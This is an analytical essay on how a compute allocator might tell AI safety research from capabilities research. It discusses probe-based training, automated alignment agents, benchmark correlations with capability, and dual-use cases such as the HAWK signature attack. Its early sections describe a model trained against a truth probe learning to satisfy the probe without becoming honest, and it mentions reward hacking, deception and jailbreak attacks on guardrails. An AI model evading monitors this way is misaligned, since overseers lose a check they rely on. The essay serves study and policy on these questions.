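Recent work uses interpretability tools during training. In February 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire described a plan for "intentional design", which means using these tools to shape what a model learns from each piece of training data. The same month, Prasad and colleagues published Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, on using interpretability to reduce hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Reducing hallucinations makes a model both safer and a better product. *Don't Fight Backprop*,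 a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with two Goodfire researchers, describes the method as a proof of concept that combines reinforcement learning with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity.

Critics worry more about losing the probe than about making a better product. A model rewarded for satisfying a probe may learn to do so without becoming more honest, and people can then no longer use that probe to check it. A participant in the RLHF debate illustrated this with two models that give identical answers, one trained against a truth probe and the other trained only to copy the first one's answers. He expected the probe to rate the first model as more truthful.

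*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) defends the research as a normal part of the field that could help safety a great deal. It also argues that the methods are too awkward to use in current frontier training to pose an imminent risk. That seems a good reason to allow small experiments. But capability scores don't measure the main danger here, so an allocator should also check whether the probe still works after training.

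### Benchmarks as targets

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule. Safety researchers build benchmarks to find out how models behave, but once a benchmark is public, a developer can keep changing a model until its score improves. Hobbhahn and Chan warned that companies might train their models until they passed tests for deception but were still deceptive in ways nobody had thought to test.

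Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, deliberately used safety benchmarks as training targets. They had AI agents look for training methods that would raise models' scores on several public benchmarks, including HarmBench, which measures whether a model complies with harmful requests, and MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that records harmful and power-seeking choices. To make it harder to improve the score without improving the behaviour, they usually had the agents optimise three to five benchmarks at once and kept another hidden from them. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

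In that study the targets were safer behaviours, so a higher score was mostly what safety researchers wanted. Scores on other tests used in safety research also depend on general ability, so a developer can raise them by building a stronger model. VisualWebArena (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) is closer to a pure capability test. AI agents attempt 910 tasks on realistic websites, and many of the tasks require them to understand images. The best agent at first completed about 16 percent of the tasks, while people completed about 89 percent.

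Later that year, Koh and other researchers used the benchmark to develop a search procedure that let an agent explore several possible actions before choosing one. The procedure raised the success rate of an agent based on GPT-4o by about 40 percent, to 26.4 percent of tasks. The researchers had learned from the benchmark where agents failed and whether a change helped, which is information people need to build better agents.

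### Agents that can do other research

Chen and colleagues built agents on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and called them automated alignment researchers. Five agents worked in parallel on each of ten failures, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. If an automated monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result. Each agent kept trying new ideas this way for up to 48 hours.

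For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

improvement = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test with a maximum of 1 would therefore close half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any one benchmark fails to improve. Their best methods closed 26 percent of the gap for sycophancy, 82 percent for deception and 96 percent for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

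The agents also beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which 28 experienced safety researchers had proposed methods, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour.

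The models that the agents trained did not become generally more capable. Chen and colleagues checked knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, and rejected any method that caused a clear decline. Instruction-following scores still fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The samples were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

Any spillover would come from the agents themselves. Someone could replace the deception benchmarks with tests of programming or mathematics and run the same loop. Chen and colleagues did not test how well this would work. But they worry that alignment research will progress more slowly than capabilities research because feedback on capabilities is easier to get, which suggests that the loop might work even better on capabilities. They have also released their code. If a cap on capabilities research exempted safety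 work, a company could develop such agents without using any of its allowance.

The software around Claude Opus 4.8 seems to have contributed something that other research teams could reuse. In the study's sycophancy experiments, removing the forum where agents shared results lowered the improvement from 23.3 to 17.1 percent, and removing the literature survey lowered it from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. Each condition was a single run, but the results are some evidence against the objection that the model did the difficult part and that any company with a similar model could write the software.

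Agents can also work on models stronger than themselves. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours and with about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet brought the early version's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. That result covers only the ten failures, and Sonnet could create training data but not new training methods.

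*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment in which the safety problem itself was close to capabilities research. Agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Safety researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The goal is for the strong model to perform as well as it would if trained on correct answers. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 97 percent of the gap to that level on one dataset after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. A method that gets good performance from poor supervision would also appeal to any company short of good training data.

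An allocator could reasonably provide compute for agents to reduce deception or study weak supervision. It would need a separate plan for what happens to the agents afterwards, because it controls the compute only until the project ends, and the software can run anywhere.

### Six papers from the CAIS cluster

CAIS lists about 50 pieces of research that its cluster has supported. It describes eight and gives little more than the authors' names for most of the rest, though the names are often enough to identify a paper. Some of the listed work is clearly safety research, such as a lie detector that asks a model unrelated questions after a suspected lie. Attacks on guardrails raise a separate problem of misuse. Six other papers are harder to classify as safety or capabilities research.

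VisualWebArena has a stronger claim to safety compute than its capability scores suggest. Society needs to know when agents can act competently on the web, and in 2024 some of the same researchers helped build 200 adversarial tasks on top of it to test whether attackers could manipulate agents. But the original benchmark measures whether an agent finishes a task, not whether it does harm, and developers can use it immediately to make agents better. An allocator could have admitted the project if the adversarial tasks had been part of the original plan. Without them, the safety case depends on later work that others might not do.

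Abdulhai, White and colleagues' *LMRL Gym* (2023) provides eight tasks for reinforcement learning over several turns of conversation. In one of them, a car dealer tries to get the highest price from a buyer. A model that learns to pursue goals through conversation might learn to manipulate people, and it is better to discover this in a simple game than in a product. But developers can also use the project's tasks and code to train more effective goal-directed agents. The safety case would be much stronger if the dealer's score counted honesty as well as the sale price.

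Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues' *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) builds on RLHF but learns directly from human preferences, without the reinforcement learning step. The team tested it mainly on simulated robots. Christiano's defence of RLHF partly applies, because a simpler way of learning what people want might help with harder alignment problems. By 2023, though, researchers had already shown that learning from human preferences was practical. The main benefit is simpler, cheaper training, which helps developers whatever they want to train.

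The case for *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) is stronger. The paper identified patterns of internal activity associated with properties such as honesty and power-seeking, and changed a model's behaviour by adjusting them. This also made models' answers more truthful. It would be perverse to reject the project because customers would value that improvement, since the extra truthfulness is the safety result.

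*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that "B is A". GPT-4, for example, could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. The paper did not improve any model, but developers could try to fix the weakness it found, which would make their models more capable. People who assess models still need to know about gaps like this, and a rule that excluded every discovery of a flaw would exclude most safety testing.

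The hardest paper to defend as safety research is *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024). Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and search engines use them to find related documents. The paper shows that feeding a text to a model twice produces better embeddings, because the model has already seen the whole text when it processes the second copy. Better embeddings might help to detect harmful content, but they would help a shopping site just as much. The work looks like capabilities research under almost any rule except one based on the researchers' general reputation.

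CAIS may never have approved that project individually. The list doesn't show what each team asked for or how much compute it used, and a researcher who already had access could have used the cluster for a side project. That would still be a false inclusion, but a longer list of eligible topics would not prevent it. CAIS would have to check what people run after giving them access.

### Committing compute before the spillover is known

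Gan's economic model shows why a small average spillover can matter to a regulator that must set a safety share in advance. Gan considers 13 possible descriptions of how safety research works, three of which include spillover. In those three, a unit of compute spent on safety also counts as 0.2 units of capabilities research. If *x* is the percentage of compute in capabilities research and *s* the percentage in safety, research moves at this speed relative to the starting allocation of 50 and 5 percent:

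relative speed = √[(*x* + 0.2*s*) / (50 + 0.2 × 5)]

If the regulator raises the safety share to 14.5 percent and leaves capabilities research at 50 percent, capabilities research speeds up only if there is spillover. In that case, the fraction is 52.9 / 51, and its square root is about 1.018, so capabilities research runs roughly 1.8 percent faster at a given level of capability.

The regulator must choose fixed shares before knowing which of the 13 descriptions is correct. Under every description, the shares must also stay within limits on lost customer services and on delays to capability milestones. Gan measures regret as the difference between the probability of catastrophe under the chosen shares and the lowest probability that a fully informed regulator could have achieved with fixed shares. Regret is at most 0.28 percentage points in the ten cases without spillover, but with spillover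 it reaches 5.9 points at the baseline budget.

The difference comes from how much service customers lose when compute goes to safety research. Without spillover, the regulator knows this loss in advance for each allocation, even if it doesn't know how productive the research will be. With spillover, better models reach customers sooner, so customers lose less than the regulator had allowed for. An informed regulator would have allocated more compute to safety research, but one that has already committed to a fixed share can't increase it.

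Most of the regret therefore comes from safety research that the regulator could have supported but didn't. When spillover is the only change, the 14.5 percent share leaves a 58.7 percent probability of catastrophe, slightly higher than the 58.1 percent without spillover because capabilities research moves faster. An informed regulator could have reduced the probability to about 53.2 percent. These figures assume a 75 percent probability under the starting allocation, and the factor of 0.2 is also an assumption, so the mechanism is more informative than the exact numbers.

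In Gan's exercise, learning whether spillover exists would eliminate the worst regret, while learning whether safety research is unproductive would leave it unchanged. But the model treats all safety compute alike, and the CAIS papers suggest that projects differ greatly. An average of 0.2 could mean one project in five is really capabilities research, in which case better screening would remove the spillover. It could also mean every project helps capabilities a little. Screening could then remove the spillover only by rejecting every project, so the regulator would have to measure the spillover and adjust the safety share as it learned more.

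## A statistical test for separating safety from general capability

Reviewers usually have to judge capability spillover by argument, because the evidence arrives after the award. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) took a statistical approach, testing dozens of language models on general ability and on safety. They found that the more capable models also scored as safer on about half of the safety benchmarks, and concluded that safety research should pursue goals that can be separated, in the data, from general capability. Their method is a good check on benchmarks, but would be a poor eligibility rule on its own.

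### One capability score for each model

The study covered 26 chat models and 27 base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training in conversation. Ren and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, in four steps:

1. They ran every model on 12 capability benchmarks, which included school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense puzzles.
2. They standardised the results, so that every benchmark had the same average and the same spread.
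3. They combined each model's 12 results into one capability score, using the first principal component.
4. They ran the models on each safety benchmark and correlated those results with the capability scores.

A principal component is a weighted sum of scores. To picture one, suppose there are only two benchmarks, and plot each model as a dot, with its mathematics score running across and its medical score running up. If models that are good at one are usually good at the other, the dots form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is the line that runs along the length of the cloud, and a model's position on that line is its capability score. With 12 benchmarks the cloud has 12 dimensions, but the calculation is the same:

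capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

Each *z* is a standardised benchmark score, and each *w* is a weight. The procedure picks the weights that spread the models out as far as possible, with the squared weights summing to 1. Among the chat models, the resulting scores ran from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, the smallest model, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. These scores are meaningful only for comparing models within the group.

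A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a forum post about the study, asked why the researchers had not simply averaged the benchmarks. In reply, adamk said that the component gives more weight to benchmarks that distinguish models well, but suspected that an average would lead to much the same conclusions.

One number can summarise many tests because models that do well on one usually do well on the rest. In *benchmark correlations*, the research group Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. But a single number loses some information. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one large component and a second, much smaller and borderline. The second roughly separates models that are good at agentic tasks from those that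 are good at vision and mathematics. A project that made models better agents could therefore add a good deal of capability that a score built from exam questions would miss.

### Comparing two rankings

For the last step, Ren and colleagues used the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps between them. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. When no models tie, the formula is:

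ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models, ranked 1 to 5 on capability, take two safety tests, one of truthfulness and one of resistance to manipulation.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Σ*d*² | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | | |
| Truthfulness rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.9 |
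| Manipulation rank | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 14 | 0.3 |

On truthfulness, only the last two models swap places, so the squared rank differences are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9. On manipulation, the squared differences are 4, 1, 4, 4 and 1, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 14)/120 = 0.3. A developer could probably get a better truthfulness score by building a stronger model, but that would be a much less reliable way to improve resistance to manipulation.

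Five models are too few for a real test. Of the 120 possible orders of five models, 41 give a correlation of 0.3 or more, so a random safety ranking would do so about a third of the time. Only five of the 120 give 0.9 or more.

The correlation uses only ranks, so it also can't show how much safety improves. The five models could score 41, 42, 43, 45 and 44 percent on truthfulness, or 10, 30, 50, 90 and 70 percent, and ρ would be 0.9 either way. In the forum discussion, adamk accepted that this matters. If strong and weak models score almost the same, a method aimed at safety will usually produce a noticeably larger gain than capability does, however high the correlation.

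### Which benchmarks tracked capability

Ren and colleagues scored models so that higher means safer, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse. They regarded correlations below 0.4 as low. The figures below are for chat models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
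| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| HarmBench with automated attacks | Refusing harmful requests despite a computer-generated suffix | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Not telling users what they want to hear | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.89 |

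WMDP's correlation with capability is −0.89, as strong as QuALITY's, because WMDP measures knowledge and then reverses the score. Ren and colleagues still considered it a suitable target for safety research, because nobody can improve a WMDP score by making a model generally more knowledgeable. They object to safety scores that rise whenever capability does, not to every score correlated with capability. However, a developer could get an excellent WMDP score by making a model worse at everything.

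For an allocator, the most useful finding may be that a benchmark's topic is a poor predictor of its correlation with capability. "Robustness" covers both HarmBench and ANLI, a set of language questions chosen because earlier models got them wrong. ANLI's correlation with capability was 0.82. An eligibility rule that listed robustness as a topic would admit projects aimed at either benchmark, even though a stronger model would do better on ANLI without any safety research.

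Even the choice of formula can matter. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it says it is 70 percent confident. Two common measures of this behaved quite differently on the same exam questions: the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, and root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of 0.20. The reason is that the Brier score adds two quantities together:

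Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

In the simplest case, a model always states the same confidence. Lower scores are better. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and always states 60 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 90 percent of the time but states only 80 percent confidence scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The second model is worse calibrated but scores better because it is right more often.

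### Separability as a definition of safety research

Ren and colleagues used these results to define AI safety, in machine-learning research, as a set of clearly delineated goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". This is a kind of rule by effect, but it depends on measured scores, while other versions depend on a reviewer's forecast.

They distrust the alternative, reasoning from first principles about what would help, and show why by listing plausible arguments for and against several fields. For example, one can argue that robustness is separate from intelligence, because even clever animals fall for optical illusions, or that it is the essence of intelligence, because it means coping with unfamiliar cases. Neither argument would let one predict such different results for ANLI and HarmBench.

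Adamk and colleagues argue for the definition partly because of compute. They expect that the compute budget for safety may be small if AI systems begin to automate AI research, and they don't want researchers to spend it on goals roughly equivalent to making models smarter, which developers will pursue anyway. They therefore think safety researchers should work on problems that will remain when models improve, and leave the others to capabilities researchers.

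Which research qualifies under this definition also changes with the technology. Ren and colleagues would like safety researchers to invent training methods that tie safety to capability, so that each stronger model is automatically safer. If a project succeeded, scores on its own benchmark would become more correlated with general capability, and similar proposals would stop counting as safety research. More or less the same thing happened to training on human preferences, which arguably qualified for safety compute until companies adopted it. MT-Bench, which measures how well a chatbot answers users, had a correlation of 0.79 with general capability.

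### What happens if an allocator uses it as a rule

An allocator that admitted only projects whose main benchmark had a correlation below 0.4 would be judging benchmarks, and very different projects can share a benchmark. GPQA, for example, consists of science questions so difficult that non-experts can't answer them even with a search engine. It was designed to help researchers study how people can get reliable answers from systems that know more than they do. One team might use it to compare ways of supervising a single, unchanged model, and another to show that a bigger model is better at physics. Because GPQA's correlation is 0.78, the allocator would reject both projects.

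Ren and colleagues respond that methods tested on such datasets mostly improve question answering, and that good norms, such as holding the model constant, don't last. For example, early work on corrupted images used measures that controlled for capability, but later researchers gradually stopped using them. This is a strong argument against a public benchmark that any company can quote, but a weaker one against a grant, because an allocator can require the fixed-model comparison as a condition of the award.

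The rule would not cover some fields. Ren and colleagues left out transparency, anomaly detection and trojans (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger) because these had no well-established benchmarks. Much of interpretability would therefore be neither eligible nor ineligible. An allocator that treated a missing correlation as a failure would exclude new problems in particular, since people have to work on a problem before anyone can build a good test for it.

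An applicant also can't supply the most important result, which is what an untried training method will do, because a benchmark's correlation describes only existing models. That correlation is available in advance for an established benchmark, and it takes fairly little compute to get for a new one once the benchmark exists. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used about 1,050 hours on Nvidia H200 chips to run 56 benchmarks on 53 models, or less than 20 hours per benchmark. This is far less than the 200,000 hours that the hypothetical self-checking team wanted.

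A commenter on the forum post, shash42, raised the related objection that more capable models tend to be newer, and developers may have put more safety work into them. A positive correlation could therefore be the result of that work rather than of capability itself. If developers started removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the correlation for WMDP would rise even though the benchmark hadn't changed. An applicant could also lower a correlation by choosing models that had received extra safety training.

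adamk agreed that the correlations aren't causal and may not hold for later models, and recommended calculating them within one class of models at a time. But adamk still thought they were a practical starting point for funders who need to know which safety problems will persist. The study's own figures support both of them. When people attacked the models with handwritten jailbreaks, the correlation between safety and capability was −0.79 among base models but only −0.31 among chat models. The way developers train a model can evidently change the relationship a great deal, and most of the models in the study were open ones from 2023 and 2024 that are now far behind the frontier.

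The self-checking project shows how the same data might be better used. In its pilot, the share of answers containing a false statement fell by 6 percentage points while the mathematics score rose by 8. Suppose that, among existing models, an 8-point gain in mathematics usually comes with a 4-point fall in false statements. Then any equally capable model would have shown about 4 of the 6 points, and the other 2 are some evidence of a separate safety benefit. This is still a comparison with a trend, which could have other causes. But it assesses the project itself, and a cut-off for the benchmark would have ignored those 2 points.

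*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) applies the same idea to whole sets of alignment tests. It predicts each model's alignment scores from its capability, subtracts the predictions and analyses what remains. One component explained 28.8 percent of the remaining variation, compared with roughly 15 to 21 percent in data with no real pattern. So some models seem to behave better than others across many tests for reasons other than general capability.

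The recommendation to leave correlated problems to capabilities researchers is harder to accept as a general rule. A property can improve with scale and still not improve enough. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 20 percent of risky conversations and its more capable successor does so in 5 percent. If people have 1,000 such conversations with the successor for every 100 they had with the old model, the number of dangerous answers still rises from 20 to 50. Ren and colleagues accept that overall risk can grow even as capability improves some safety properties, because stronger models are also more useful for building weapons. Their advice makes most sense where companies have a commercial reason to solve the problem soon, since reserved compute would then add little, but a correlation with capability can't establish whether companies have such a reason.

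### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. A test that gave models random scores would have a correlation near zero and would pass the 0.4 rule. Ren and colleagues say that low correlations don't establish the quality of the bias benchmarks in their study. An allocator also needs to know whether a benchmark has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it claims to measure.

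Many benchmarks offer little evidence of this. For Bean, Kearns and colleagues' *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 percent of the papers defined what they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem, because people disagree about what a word like "harmlessness" means. Only 53 percent of the papers gave evidence for construct validity, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without such estimates or tests, a reader can't tell whether a model that scores two points higher is safer or scored higher by chance.

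Safety is especially hard to test because researchers have to simplify it twice, first by turning an idea such as harmlessness into a set of prompts and then by turning the answers into a number. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68 percent used single, isolated exchanges with a model. A model that refuses one blunt request may still comply over a long conversation, or do harm while carrying out a task that initially looked harmless.

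If several benchmarks measure the same property, they should rank models in a similar order. Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks by the concept they were supposed to test and found that safety benchmarks often didn't do this. Among benchmarks for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative. The way a benchmark was scored predicted its results better than its subject did. Benchmarks that used an AI model as the judge tended to produce similar results, whatever they were about. Desai and colleagues add that weak agreement needn't mean bad design, since a concept like bias may have several parts that don't correlate.

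They also found that some benchmarks labelled as safety tests behave like capability tests. In one question from BBQ, a bias benchmark, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A sexist model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, and it is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

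Safety may not be a single trait that a benchmark can measure. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compares 134 models on eight benchmarks and finds three distinct abilities. One is strictness in refusing requests. Models that score well on it tend to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises refusals of harmless requests. A project that made a model stricter would therefore raise its score on some safety benchmarks and lower it on another, and the allocator would have to decide which result mattered.

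Given these problems, a high correlation may be a reason to build a better test before giving up on the topic. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) did this for honesty. TruthfulQA mostly measures whether a model knows the right answer, but a model can know the truth and lie about it. MASK therefore asks each model the same factual question in two ways. A neutral version, repeated to check for consistency, establishes what the model believes. Another version pressures the model to say something else, for example by asking it to write a misleading press statement. If the answer under pressure contradicts the model's belief, it counts as a lie, even if the belief is mistaken.

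Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy but −0.60 with honesty. An allocator that had ruled truthfulness research ineligible because of the TruthfulQA result would have excluded work on a problem that scaling was not solving.

Later studies that repeated the comparison between safety and capability found very different correlations. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models misuse dangerous tools under pressure, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general ability. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) combined 37 kinds of behaviour into one alignment score and found a correlation of 0.72 with capability across 19 models, so capability accounted for about half the variance in alignment scores. Both used realistic scenarios, but they tested different behaviours in different models and measured capability differently.

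Some of the disagreement could also be chance. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared benchmarks for AI agents and at first found an apparent trade-off between two of them, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. Once they had tested 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 would have shown a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

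One of their benchmarks, R-Judge, shows how easily an applicant could get around a fixed cut-off. In R-Judge, models read records of what AI agents did and label each one safe or unsafe. On the benchmark's official score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models. When Wang and colleagues rescored the same answers with equal weight on safe and unsafe records, the correlation with a standard knowledge test was 0.71, but it fell to 0.16 when they counted only how many safe records a model recognised. Under a limit of 0.4, R-Judge would count as capabilities research by the first of these scores and safety research by the second.

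## Defensive projects that could also help attackers

A safety project can be dangerous without making any AI model more capable. Suppose a team uses an existing model to search a web browser for security flaws. There is no capability spillover because the model doesn't improve, but the team now has a list of ways to break into other people's computers. The browser's maintainers need that list to fix the flaws, and a criminal who got it first could use it to attack. This is a dual-use defensive project, meaning that it aims to protect people or systems but its results could also help an attacker.

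A test for spillover doesn't show whether a project could help attackers. Dean and Larsen's strict rule would not count the browser search as capabilities research, because it has no effect on capabilities. The rule would count the self-checking project, although it is hard to see how anyone could attack people with a model that makes fewer false statements. An allocator therefore has to ask about misuse separately, and the answer depends partly on the field.

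In software security, finding flaws has become easier than fixing them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it has kept from general release, to search their own code. Anthropic reports in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within roughly two months, and that the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching them. Awarding compute only for more searching could therefore add to the stock of known but unrepaired flaws, which would be valuable to attackers if stolen. The same compute would be safer in a project that also writes and tests the patches.

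In adversarial testing, researchers attack AI models to see whether they can get past the guardrails. A company can fix a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. A new way past guardrails is therefore more dangerous if it works on open models, and a reviewer can ask in advance which models the team will test.

Biosecurity differs from computer security and cryptography because the research can create the danger. A software flaw exists whether or not anyone looks for it, and someone else may find it, but a more transmissible virus might not exist until a laboratory makes one. Vaccinating a population also takes far longer than updating a browser. These differences are one reason governments ban funding for some biology experiments but encourage people to break codes.

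### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message or website is genuine. Its designers built it to resist quantum computers, which could eventually break most signature schemes now in use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for new schemes of this kind in 2022, and by May 2026 HAWK was one of nine candidates left.

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Mythos Preview and an Anthropic researcher found a weakness in HAWK that experts had missed in two years of review. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the mathematics behind HAWK. Several copies of the model worked together in an isolated environment with mathematical software and published papers, while the researcher advised them on things like keeping track of ideas. Finding, developing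 and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model use. Anthropic gives a single safety fellow more than that in compute over seven months, so an allocator can't assume that only large awards need a check for misuse.

For HAWK-256, the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic's program should take about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. For HAWK-512, a serious candidate for everyday use, the estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ operations, which is still far more than any real computer can perform. But the designers would have had to double the size of HAWK's keys to restore the security they had promised, and HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency.

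Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. It published the attack on 28 July and told NIST's public mailing list at the same time. The designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK the next day, as NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* records. By then they had known about the attack for at least four weeks.

### What an allocator could have known

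Suppose the researcher had asked an outside allocator for the $100,000. A reviewer could have established four reassuring facts before the work began:

- Nobody relied on HAWK, because it was only a candidate.
- NIST wanted people to attack it. In December 2025, Liu (2025), in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, encouraged cryptographers on NIST's behalf to try to break the remaining candidates.
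- The designers had published HAWK-256, which is deliberately weak, as a target for such attempts.
- The people who needed to know about a flaw were easy to identify, and they could remove the danger by changing or withdrawing the scheme.

These facts made the work defensive, and none of them depends on the researcher's motives. Breaking HAWK and publishing the result would have helped the public just as much if the researcher had been malicious. Publishing a similar attack on a scheme that protects bank transfers could have done great harm, even with good intentions.

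The reviewer could not have known whether the attack on HAWK would succeed or whether it would affect other schemes. The second uncertainty was more serious because HAWK is related to Falcon, a signature scheme that NIST is standardizing, and a method that broke one might have broken the other. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) explains that the attack did not break Falcon because Falcon's security rests on a different mathematical problem. An expert might have predicted this but could not have guaranteed it before the attack was found.

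Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to study the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The first reassuring fact did not apply here, because AES protects much of the world's internet traffic. The model attacked a version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. Cryptographers normally measure a cipher's safety margin by attacking reduced versions like this. The model made the best previous attack 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack remains completely impractical and does not work on the full cipher. Choosing a weakened target limited the risk, as it had with HAWK-256. But researchers study weakened ciphers to learn methods that might one day work on the full one, so the risk was low but not zero.

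Anthropic says researchers should consider how to respond if a model finds a flaw that would immediately affect systems in use, and that universities, governments and industry need to help work this out. An allocator should decide how it wants teams to respond before it awards the compute. If a result turns out to affect a deployed system, the award could at a minimum require the team to stop, tell a named contact and keep the result private.

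### How biology defines research of concern

Biology has the most developed rules for this problem. Until 2026, US federal policy covered "dual use research of concern", meaning legitimate work that someone could readily turn to harm, and experiments on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. On 20 July the United States Government (2026) replaced those rules with its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which moves from lists of covered agents and experiments to a general assessment of risk.

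The central category is dangerous gain-of-function research, which is defined by two conditions. First, the project "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes, which include making a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, and re-creating an extinct one. Second, it could have significant negative consequences for society, such as a surge in hospital admissions or serious damage to agriculture. The first condition covers both aims and effects, so a well-intentioned project can still meet it by achieving one of the outcomes or having a substantial risk of doing so.

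Federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research at all. They may fund "potential" cases, where experts would see a non-trivial likelihood of such an outcome, but only after a review in several stages:

1. The lead researcher states in writing whether the project falls into either category.
2. If it might, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution analyse its risks and benefits.
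3. If an agency is considering the proposal for funding, they add a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it can't become dangerous.
4. A single independent body for the whole government reviews the plan, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation.

The duty continues after the award. If the work starts to look like dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must halt it immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours. If the researcher fails to comply, the institution can lose its current funding and up to five years of eligibility. The independent body may also audit up to 25 percent of researchers' statements that their projects raised no concern.

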